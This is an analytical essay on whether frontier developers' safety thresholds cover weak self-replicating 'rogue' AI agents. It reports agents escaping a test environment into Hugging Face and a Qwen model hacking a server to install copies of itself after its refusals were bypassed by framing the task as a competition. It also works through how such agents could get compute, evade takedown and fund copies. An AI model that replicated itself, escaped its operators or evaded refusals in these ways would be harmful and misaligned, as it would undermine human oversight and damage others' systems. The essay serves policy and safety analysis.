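# Do AI research automation thresholds leave weaker rogue agents without an owner?

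## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies in which they promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some thresholds are release gates, which means the company may not deploy a model, or publish it for download, until the safeguards are in place. In 2023 both companies counted a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and keep running there, among the dangerous abilities. Neither gates a release on that ability today. Their thresholds for what a model can do on its own now mainly concern whether it can do, or greatly speed up, AI research, the work of building better models.

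A test from May 2026 shows the kind of case that might fall outside the newer rules. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a copy of itself there. It left a working copy in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Such a model is far from able to automate AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that even Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, had not crossed the research threshold the company used at the time, though it conceded that such judgements were getting harder to make with confidence.

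OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies bind only the companies that wrote them, so they don't cover the Qwen model, which Alibaba trained and published. Even if one of those companies had trained an identical model, its research threshold would have been the wrong test, because a model needs far less skill to copy itself to a badly defended server than to replace a research staff. This gap may not be a problem, since a weak agent may not last long or do much damage, and other bodies may already deal with it.

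### Models, agents and copies

A model's weights are the numbers that its training produces. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model without the developer's involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access, so they can cut off a customer or withdraw a model. Alibaba cannot withdraw a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that somebody has already downloaded, or stop them from using it. It also cannot rely on the model's trained refusals, because users can remove them with fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Air and colleagues could get past the refusals just by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

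A sub-frontier model is one clearly less capable than the best models of its time. Here that usually means an open-weight model some months behind the leaders, or one small enough to run on cheap hardware. The level of skill the term describes rises as the best models improve. For example, the small Qwen model did better at copying than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier and which never completed the exercise.

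A language model by itself only produces text. A harness is software that turns that text into action. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results to the model, keeps some memory and repeats the process. A model with a harness and tools is an agent, which can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. In the Qwen tests, the harness carried out every command automatically.

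Autonomous replication means that an agent sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. A full copy needs the weights, a program to run them, the harness and the instructions. Open and closed models differ in whether an agent can get the weights. The Claude and GPT agents that Air and colleagues tested showed that they could do the work of copying, but they had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, another company's model.

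OpenAI uses a broader term, autonomous replication and adaptation. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, whether on instruction or on the agent's own initiative. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition excludes anything that relies on abilities OpenAI tracks separately, such as hacking. An agent could therefore replicate and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition.

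### Four situations that "rogue" blurs

In ordinary use, "rogue" describes many kinds of AI behaviour. Furze's *Rogue AI* lists break-ins by large laboratories' models, an AI assistant that bumped a stranger off a gym waitlist, and a swarm of open-source agents that took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific region. For deciding who should act, it is more useful to define a rogue agent narrowly, as one that keeps acting with no person or organisation in control of it. The gym assistant is not rogue in this sense because it was working for someone.

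A rogue agent can start with someone deliberately releasing an agent that spreads, much as criminals already release computer worms. While that person can direct it or call it back, it remains their tool, however harmful. It becomes rogue when they can no longer control its copies. The agent needs no drive of its own to survive, because an instruction to survive is enough. Air and colleagues think that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such an agent.

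Abandonment requires less capability from the agent. Suppose somebody sets up an agent to trade or answer messages, then loses interest. The agent keeps running as long as the account that pays for its server has money. Nobody has broken into anything and the agent may never copy itself, so a replication test would miss it. But a company probably has a record of the customer and can end the contract.

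An agent escapes when it gets away from an operator who wants to keep control of it. It needs both the ability and the inclination to leave, and the Qwen experiment is evidence only about ability, since the prompt ordered the copying. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, although other researchers have provoked copying attempts under special conditions. An agent built on a closed model also has to steal or rebuild the model's weights, while one built on an open-weight model can download them.

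Much of the recent press coverage concerns a different case, an agent that breaks out of a laboratory's test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models. But OpenAI could still run or stop the model. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, urges scepticism about the claim that such models have "gone rogue". He is right that the term does not fit, at least in its narrow sense, though the distinction matters little to a company whose systems an agent has entered.

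The remedies differ accordingly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that after the incident the company disconnected its frontier training computers from the internet, isolated the models more strictly inside virtual machines and extended its monitoring to every internal use that involves tools. These measures all depend on OpenAI controlling the weights and the machines, so they don't help against a copy of Qwen on someone else's server.

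### What it means to own the risk

A risk has an owner when some body has a standing duty to deal with it, the means to do so and someone to answer to if it fails. For rogue agents the work divides into five jobs:

- measuring whether models have the relevant abilities
- gating releases, that is, holding a model back until safeguards are in place
- watching for live cases
- shutting those cases down
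- answering for the harm, which includes paying for it

With a closed model, one company can do most of this. It tests the model, decides whether to release it, sees how customers use it and can switch it off. Publishing the weights divides these jobs among different organizations. Air and colleagues measured what Qwen3.6-27B can do, but they had no duty to test it and no say in whether Alibaba published it. Alibaba controlled the release, but it could no longer restrict access once other people had downloaded the weights. A cloud company can disconnect a machine it rents out, but not another company's machines, and it may have had no part in testing or releasing the model. Watching for live cases requires visibility across many networks, which a model's developer does not have.

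Who answers for the harm depends on how the agent got loose. A court can hold someone who launched a spreading agent to account if the police can find them. If the agent was abandoned, the argument is likely to be about negligence. If it escaped, the argument is likely to be about whether the operator, the publisher of the weights or the owner of a badly secured server should have prevented it. So the question of whether the risk has an owner needs five answers, one for each job, because a body may do one job well while nobody does the next.

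### How the developers' rules changed

Air and colleagues mention that both companies have removed replication from the rules that trigger safeguards. The companies' own documents confirm this and add some detail that matters for weaker models.

Anthropic issued the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion, a participant quotes the trigger for ASL-3 as "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". Anthropic's later changelog confirms that the policy had a replication threshold and that reaching it automatically raised the safety standard.

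OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Its model autonomy category had four levels of risk, from low to critical. A model was critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", steal its own weights despite the security in place at the time, or do AI research fully on its own. Any one of these abilities was enough, so a model that could support itself and spread but was very bad at research would still have counted as critical. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and it would not develop a critical model further.

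Anthropic moved first, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from 15 October of that year, reduced the replication trigger to a checkpoint. On reaching a checkpoint, the company would test more thoroughly and speed up its preparations, but would not automatically raise its safeguards. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks of two to eight hours, and the policy mentioned replication only as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention. The same version introduced a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said it reduced the replication trigger because replication at the levels it had first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, an explanation preserved in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

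A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another LessWrong discussion, objected that the company had "downgraded" the trigger and no longer promised any particular action. The commenter was right that the ability to replicate no longer obliged Anthropic to raise its safeguards. But the objection is slightly overstated, because Anthropic committed to testing for the full research threshold at the checkpoint and reporting on its progress, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security at least nearly ready by then.

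OpenAI split up its autonomy category on 15 April 2025. Self-improvement, the ability to accelerate AI research, became a Tracked Category, the kind with thresholds and required safeguards. Replication became a Research Category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes Research Categories as areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough. For Research Categories, it promises to develop such accounts, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. Of the five jobs, OpenAI kept part of the measuring for replication and gave up the gating. A model that spreads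 by hacking well-defended systems could still be gated indirectly, because it could reach the cybersecurity threshold, which remains in force.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, was a complete rewrite. Version 3.4, of 8 July, lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It has no threshold for replication. The threshold for misaligned AI concerns sabotage by systems that an organisation already relies on heavily, which in the near term means mostly systems inside AI companies. That danger differs from the one posed by a cheap agent on somebody else's server.

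OpenAI's framework may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was working on a new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still rated the company's newest model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 version.

The old rules might not have stopped a model like Qwen3.6-27B, even if OpenAI or Anthropic had built it. OpenAI's critical level required a model to survive profitably in the wild. The Qwen agent earned nothing, and its prompt named the server to attack, which had no real defences. Anthropic's "early signs" standard is a closer fit, but the company tied it to its own list of test tasks, and nobody has reported Qwen's score on them. If the model had met that standard, publishing it openly would have been very hard to defend, because ASL-3 includes protecting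 the weights from theft. Neither company's current rules set a level of replication ability, early or advanced, at which it must hold a model back.

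## What AI research automation thresholds measure

The thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic kept for autonomous ability measure what a model does for the company that built it. OpenAI compares its researchers' output with their output in 2024, and Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without help from AI. A copy of a small model on a hijacked server has no research staff to speed up, so it can't register on either measure. This matters if a model could become dangerous outside its developer's control before it reached some other threshold.

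### OpenAI: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time

OpenAI sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It also reaches Critical if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and the company can sustain that pace for several months.

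OpenAI does the testing itself. Before it deploys a frontier model to customers, its staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. They do the same for an internal agent that is a large advance on earlier ones, and for a change such as publishing a model's weights. The group can ask for deeper tests and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside evaluators take part only if OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible for a given deployment.

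OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For self-improvement, the only specific measure it lists is a set standard of security controls. At Critical, the company must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. When OpenAI published the framework, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet done this.

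Another post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the fivefold test comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI has to act. That is roughly right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the old pace yield 35 months of progress. The post also objects that OpenAI never defines "several months" or "generational improvement", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 documentation. The objection about lateness is the weakest, because OpenAI could declare a model Critical earlier by judging it a superhuman researcher. But the framework states no test for that either, so OpenAI would have to rely on its own judgement.

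OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a new approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. The April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be the latest.

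### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration", meaning double the normal rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Two normal years therefore bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. A company that made the 81-fold gain in one year would have doubled its rate of progress, but an 18-fold gain would not be enough. On the same baseline, OpenAI's fivefold pace would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000, in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough by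 itself, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 to make this clear.

The new pace must be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be double what the company would expect today without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

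Anthropic's own experts assess all this in Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. It adds separate analyses when it deploys a model that is much more capable, or poses much greater risks, than those it has already covered. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports. Outside review is required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the risk.

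Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this last goal in October for its filters against biological weapons.

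None of these plans obliges Anthropic to withhold a model. Under the policy it had in May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. It now promises to delay development and deployment as needed only if it is ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That seems fair for the research threshold, and calling this threshold a release gate would be an exaggeration.

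The threshold had its first serious test in autumn 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a document dated the day before, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the pace of progress is a property of the company and its whole series of models, not of any single model.

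The pace was also hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could have been above or below the twofold threshold.

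Anthropic and METR had already disagreed about July's models. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

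Outsiders can do little to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

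Also in November, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model until January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It set up restricted computing clusters to make model weights harder to steal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is also trying out a 14-day restriction after it trains each more capable model.

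### Google DeepMind: acceleration and full automation

Google DeepMind made a similar change to its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, from May 2024, included a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company dropped that level in February 2025. The September 2025 version has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind runs its own early-warning tests, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a level. Once a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. If the level is for advanced research ability, the company also reviews a safety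 case before using the model on a large scale internally.

### The case that other thresholds cover replication

A developer could drop its replication threshold without neglecting the danger if its models always reached another threshold first. The argument has five steps:

1. A loose agent can do severe harm only if it can survive determined efforts to stop it.
2. An agent that can survive such efforts is also very good at hacking or at AI research.
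3. The developer will therefore find that the model has crossed its hacking or research threshold before the model can survive on the loose.
4. At that point the developer has to protect the model's weights from theft.
5. A model that can't obtain its own weights can't run copies of itself elsewhere, so it never gets loose.

How well this works depends on what counts as replication. In strong replication, an agent survives sustained attempts to shut it down and earns enough to cover its costs. In weak replication, it spreads across poorly defended machines as long as nobody tries very hard to stop it.

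The order of capabilities that the argument assumes is plausible for strong replication. Security teams hunting an agent can close the holes it uses and share the traces it leaves. The agent then has to find new ways into better-defended systems, which is close to what OpenAI means by High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. A strong replicator also has to earn money, rent machines and repair its own software without help. An agent that could do all of this would probably also be useful in AI research, though it might be far from replacing a research staff.

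The coverage argument has exceptions even here. An agent might survive by fraud or persuasion, for example by opening accounts under false names or talking people into running it on their machines, and it might need little hacking and no research. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication, which leaves out the abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere, covers this kind of case. OpenAI would not need the category if the coverage argument had no exceptions.

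The argument is also weaker for Anthropic, whose policy has no cybersecurity threshold. Its threshold for misaligned AI concerns a different danger, so Anthropic has to rely mostly on the research threshold to catch rogue agents. According to Zinner, Anthropic thinks even Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing its research staff. A model could become a very good hacker well before it could replace them. Anthropic might reach the threshold earlier through the doubling in pace, but that would be little evidence of whether a particular model could survive on its own.

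The third step also assumes that the developer notices in time. Zinner found that Anthropic amended its stock-market filing in early November to admit that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. Benchmark scores show the results of research the company has already done. So even if a model crossed the research threshold first, its developer might find out too late to act.

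Weak replication comes before AI research automation. Qwen3.6-27B can already do it, although it is nowhere near automating AI research. Breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server is much easier than attacking a hardened one. The first step of the argument is somewhat reassuring here, because an agent that can't survive a serious effort to stop it may not do severe harm. But somebody would have to make that effort, and the thresholds don't assign it to anyone.

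Publishing the weights undoes the fourth and fifth steps for both grades. Once people have copies, a developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can no longer keep the weights from them. Strong replication would then become a problem as soon as an open-weight model was capable of it. Mathur reports Amodei's view that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. If open-weight models trail the strongest closed models by the same amount, others might have about that long to prepare after the closed models are found to be capable of strong replication.

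Securing a closed model's weights doesn't fully contain the model either. In the copying tests, the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen's weights rather than their own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company still controlled the model. Neither case counts as strong replication, but both show that an agent can cause trouble outside its developer's systems without stealing its own weights.

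### What OpenAI kept, and what it gave up

OpenAI can reply that other parts of its framework cover the replication risk. The cybersecurity threshold covers the hacking that a strong replicator would probably need, and OpenAI does act on it. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity, and in August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. It then kept many research tasks that used Astra on hold until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI also said in August that, under its new monitoring system, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. For a strong model that OpenAI controls, these precautions are more useful than a separate replication score would be.

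The framework's Research Categories also still include this risk. Alongside replication, they list long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model if a model reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category. Concern about autonomy can therefore add to the precautions for a model that has already crossed another threshold.

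This reply works fairly well for strong replication but poorly for weak replication. On a strict reading, a weak agent that spreads by hacking doesn't count as autonomous replication, because it uses an ability that OpenAI tracks separately, and it isn't good enough at hacking to reach High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI may also relax its own safeguards in a Tracked Category if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The release of a powerful open-weight model could meet this condition, so open releases, which fall outside the rules, might also loosen them for closed models.

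The difference between the two kinds of category is largely one of obligation, as the duties in OpenAI's framework show:

| | Tracked Category | Research Category |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before each deployment that the framework covers | Work on better tests, with no schedule for individual models |
| Levels | High and Critical | None |
| Safeguards | Before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | None required for the category alone |
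| Internal review | The Safety Advisory Group considers each model's results | The group receives periodic reviews and may recommend changes |
| Publication | Results for major deployments, with redactions where necessary | Summaries of findings where feasible |

If OpenAI found that a new model was good at replicating itself, it could publish a summary of the finding and release the model without breaking its own rules, as long as the model stayed below the thresholds in the Tracked Categories. The rules would also let it release the model without testing for replication. OpenAI's listed response to the risk is to make replication a Tracked Category, but it sets no date for this change and no test result that would trigger it.

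In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the removal of persuasion from the 2025 framework. OpenAI had removed it because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI was still responsible, because society could not cope with a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief, which was roughly OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion. He wrote that a company needs to track and evaluate risks "long before they become problems". He also cited OpenAI's o3, which recommended restoring persuasion as at least a Research Category, the status that replication already has.

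His principle applies to replication too. If a company waits, as OpenAI does, for a mature account of how replication would lead to severe harm, it will probably start regular testing late. OpenAI could answer that tests are of little use until someone knows which result should trigger which safeguard. That answer was more convincing in April 2025 than it is now, at least for weak replication, which Air and colleagues have since measured with a fairly simple exercise. But weak replication may never cause harm on the scale OpenAI requires before it tracks a risk. If so, OpenAI's criteria would leave it untracked even if models could do it easily.

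## How a weaker agent could keep itself running and spread

To spread, an agent too weak to speed up anyone's research would have to get more computing power, install and start a copy of itself, and keep that copy running long enough to do the same. A weak agent may manage one stage and fail at the next, so a successful copying test is only limited evidence that a population of such agents would grow.

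### The replication cycle

An agent can rent computing power, accept it as a gift or steal it. Renting takes money and usually an account in somebody's name. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that agents lack the personal identity that banks ask for. They expect such agents to rely on cryptocurrency, because whoever holds the key to a wallet controls the money in it, and some model services and cloud companies already accept cryptocurrency. Where a company checks identity, the agent needs a human helper or has to deceive the company. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small company operated by an AI, but a human still had to open the accounts and supply a prepaid card.

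An agent could use free hosting plans, though these are usually too small to run a capable language model, or accept gifts from people who like the idea of independent agents. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, reports that its author has met people who intend to release swarms of such agents, some as performance art and some because they don't believe software can be dangerous. A few of these people are well funded.

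An agent that steals computing power doesn't need money or an identity, but it has to find a machine that can run it. A model of useful size needs a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, with enough memory to hold the weights. Few servers reachable over the internet have one. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both reachable and easy to break into, a step their own tests did not include.

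To place the copy, the agent mainly has to move a large file. The weights of the biggest Qwen model in the same tests take up about 119 GB, which would take 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and a little over a day on a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. The agent can also download the weights from a public site, as some did without prompting. It then has to install the software that runs the model and adapt it to the machine. The whole process took 30 to 60 minutes per copy in the laboratory. When it failed after the break-in, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the agent ran out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at once.

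There is much less evidence about how long a copy would last. Air and colleagues counted a copy as working once it answered requests, and they ended their longest chain of copies after less than three hours. On the open internet, a copy might have to last for weeks. It would have to pay rent or go unnoticed by the machine's owner, and recover from crashes, updates and closed accounts. Even an agent with money would stop if a hosting company shut down its only server.

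Agents are known to be weak at long tasks of this kind. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that agents do best in fields such as programming, where errors show up quickly. They struggle with long-term planning because they can't easily check whether a plan is good, and early mistakes affect every later step.

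The copy then repeats the cycle with the same weights and instructions, and therefore the same weaknesses. If a hosting company learns to recognise one copy, it may be able to remove many others in the same way. A stronger agent could split its copies into groups that work differently, so that discovering one group would not expose the rest. A weak model would probably find this hard to organise.

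### Copying the weights or only the text files

An agent can also spread without copying a model. OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, stores an agent's instructions, personality and notes in a few text files totaling about 50 KB. That is roughly a millionth of the size of Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights take up about 54 GB at two bytes per parameter. Anyone can download the harness. Each copy of the agent sends its requests to a company that runs a model, and somebody pays for the answers. The copy needs only a cheap server without a GPU, and a free hosting plan may be enough.

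This makes it easy for even a fairly weak agent to place and start a copy, but the agent then depends on the company that runs the model. If that company learns to recognise the agent's requests, it can cut off every copy that uses its service. A copy with its own weights doesn't depend on such a company, because it does all its computing on the machine it occupies. Whoever controls that machine can switch off that copy, but not copies on other machines.

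A text-file agent that loses its model supplier can look for another. It has only a few companies to choose from if it needs one of the best closed models, but many more if an open-weight model will do, because any hosting company can download the weights and sell access.

The difference between the two kinds of agent is likely to shrink as open-weight models improve. In early 2026 open models were still poor at long tasks, so the few companies with good enough closed models were in a strong position to intervene. Once a downloadable model is good enough, the same text files can run on it. An agent could then use a commercial service for as long as the company tolerated it, and switch to its own copy of the weights after that. Clark wrote in *Into the mist* in February 2026 that the ability to control agents through proprietary platforms then "drops to zero", and that agents will spread as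 far as the available computing power allows. Clark is right about the companies that sell access to closed models, but hosting companies would still control the machines.

Open-weight models can already support agents for weeks if people provide the infrastructure. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 trading agents built on Qwen3-235B, which ran for 21 days and called the model 7.5 million times. A laboratory had built the platform they ran on, so they did not have to find servers or repair their own software. Even if agents built on open models become able to do those things, text-file agents will probably remain, since they can run on machines far too small for a capable model.

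### When a population grows

Whether copying leads to growth depends on three quantities. Let *k* be the number of attempts each copy makes per month, *p* the share of attempts that produce a working copy, and *L* the average number of months a copy survives. The number of working copies that an average copy leaves behind is then

R = k × p × L

Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, even if some copies do well.

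Qu and colleagues say agents must start new copies faster than others take copies down, which is equivalent to R > 1. Each copy produces k × p new ones a month, and if copies last L months on average, a fraction 1/L of them disappears each month. Growth therefore requires k × p > 1/L, and multiplying both sides by L gives k × p × L > 1, or R > 1. L has to account for every way a copy can end, including crashes and unpaid bills.

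Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy makes 10 attempts a month to copy itself, 5% of attempts succeed, and copies last three months on average. R is then 10 × 0.05 × 3, or 1.5. A hundred copies leave 150 successors, those leave 225, and the tenth generation has about 5,800. If defenders find copies sooner, so that they last only one month, R falls to 0.5 even though the agents are as good at copying themselves as before. The original hundred then leave 50 successors, those leave 25, and the line dies out after about 100 successors in total. At 10 attempts a month and a 5% success rate, the population grows only if copies last more than two months on average.

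Defenders have much less time if the agents work faster. At 10 attempts a day and the same success rate, each copy produces about 15 new ones a month, and defenders have to remove the average copy within two days. The copying times measured in the laboratory allow this pace, but there may not be enough badly defended machines with GPUs to sustain it.

The success rate in the formula is also lower than the rate in a laboratory test, because the test starts with a suitable target. If only one in a hundred machines an agent tried had both a suitable GPU and a usable weakness, a laboratory rate of 33% would become 0.33%. At 10 attempts a month, copies would then have to survive about 30 months to replace themselves.

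None of the three quantities is fixed. Attempts become less productive as agents use up the easy targets or compete with each other for paid work. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a fictional case in which thousands of agents fill up the freelance platforms and some lineages run out of money. In the same story, agents pass lessons on to their copies, which become more efficient with each generation. This could happen, but Qu and colleagues warn that agents revising their own methods can also spoil what used to work. The next open-weight release is a more dependable source of improvement, and it could raise the success rate of every agent able to download it.

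### What an agent would have to earn

Running costs are the only limit on replication that is built into the technology, according to Hyperdimensional. An ordinary computer worm needs very little computing power, while a language model needs a lot for as long as it runs. Qu and colleagues say an agent can pay its own way only if its expected income at least covers the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making payments and redoing failed work.

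To keep running on rented hardware, an agent must earn at least enough to pay the rent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median hourly prices for November 2026, and multiplying these by 730 hours gives the monthly cost. The last column of the table shows how many $40 jobs would cover that cost, using the LessWrong essay's price for a simple web page.

| Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per month | $40 jobs needed per month |
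|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | $0.48 | $350 | 9 |
| One RTX 5090 | $0.72 | $526 | 14 |
| One A100 | $1.94 | $1,416 | 36 |
| Two H100s | $7.84 | $5,723 | 144 |

Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 and their largest Qwen model on two H100s. The two RTX cards are consumer hardware and could hold the smaller model only in compressed form. To keep running on an A100, an agent would have to finish more than one $40 job a day, before counting platform fees, refunds and unsuccessful bids. Sarı finds that interruptible rentals of this class of chip cost 46% less, but the hosting company can end them at short notice, which would reduce how long the agent runs.

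An agent that breaks even can keep itself running, but it needs a surplus to spread. Suppose an agent on an A100 earns $1,600 a month and saves a month's rent before it launches each copy. The $184 left each month after its own rent pays for a new copy about every eight months, so copies would have to survive longer than that on average for the population to grow.

The agent's creator may also want a share. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangements paying the creator will appear before fully independent ones. If all the copies draw on one wallet, the creator can stop them from multiplying by emptying it, so they aren't yet rogue in the narrow sense.

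GPU rental prices have so far risen, although Qu and colleagues argue that falling infrastructure costs will make more kinds of work profitable for agents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported earlier in 2026 that H100 rents had risen by 40%, and Sarı's median for chips of the A100 and H100 generations rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Improvements in smaller models are more likely than falling rents to make agents cheaper.

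An agent on a hijacked machine pays no rent, so it does not have to earn money. But the machine's owner pays for the electricity and loses the use of the GPU, and so has a reason to investigate. The agent will therefore probably be shut down sooner than one that rents its hardware.

### Evidence that agents can earn money unaided

Agents have so far shown little sign that they can earn this much without help. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents each managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, and four did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules. The trading agents built on Qwen3-235B used real money supplied by their users and showed no skill at predicting which way prices would move. A later fleet from the same laboratory, which made mostly simulated trades, lost money.

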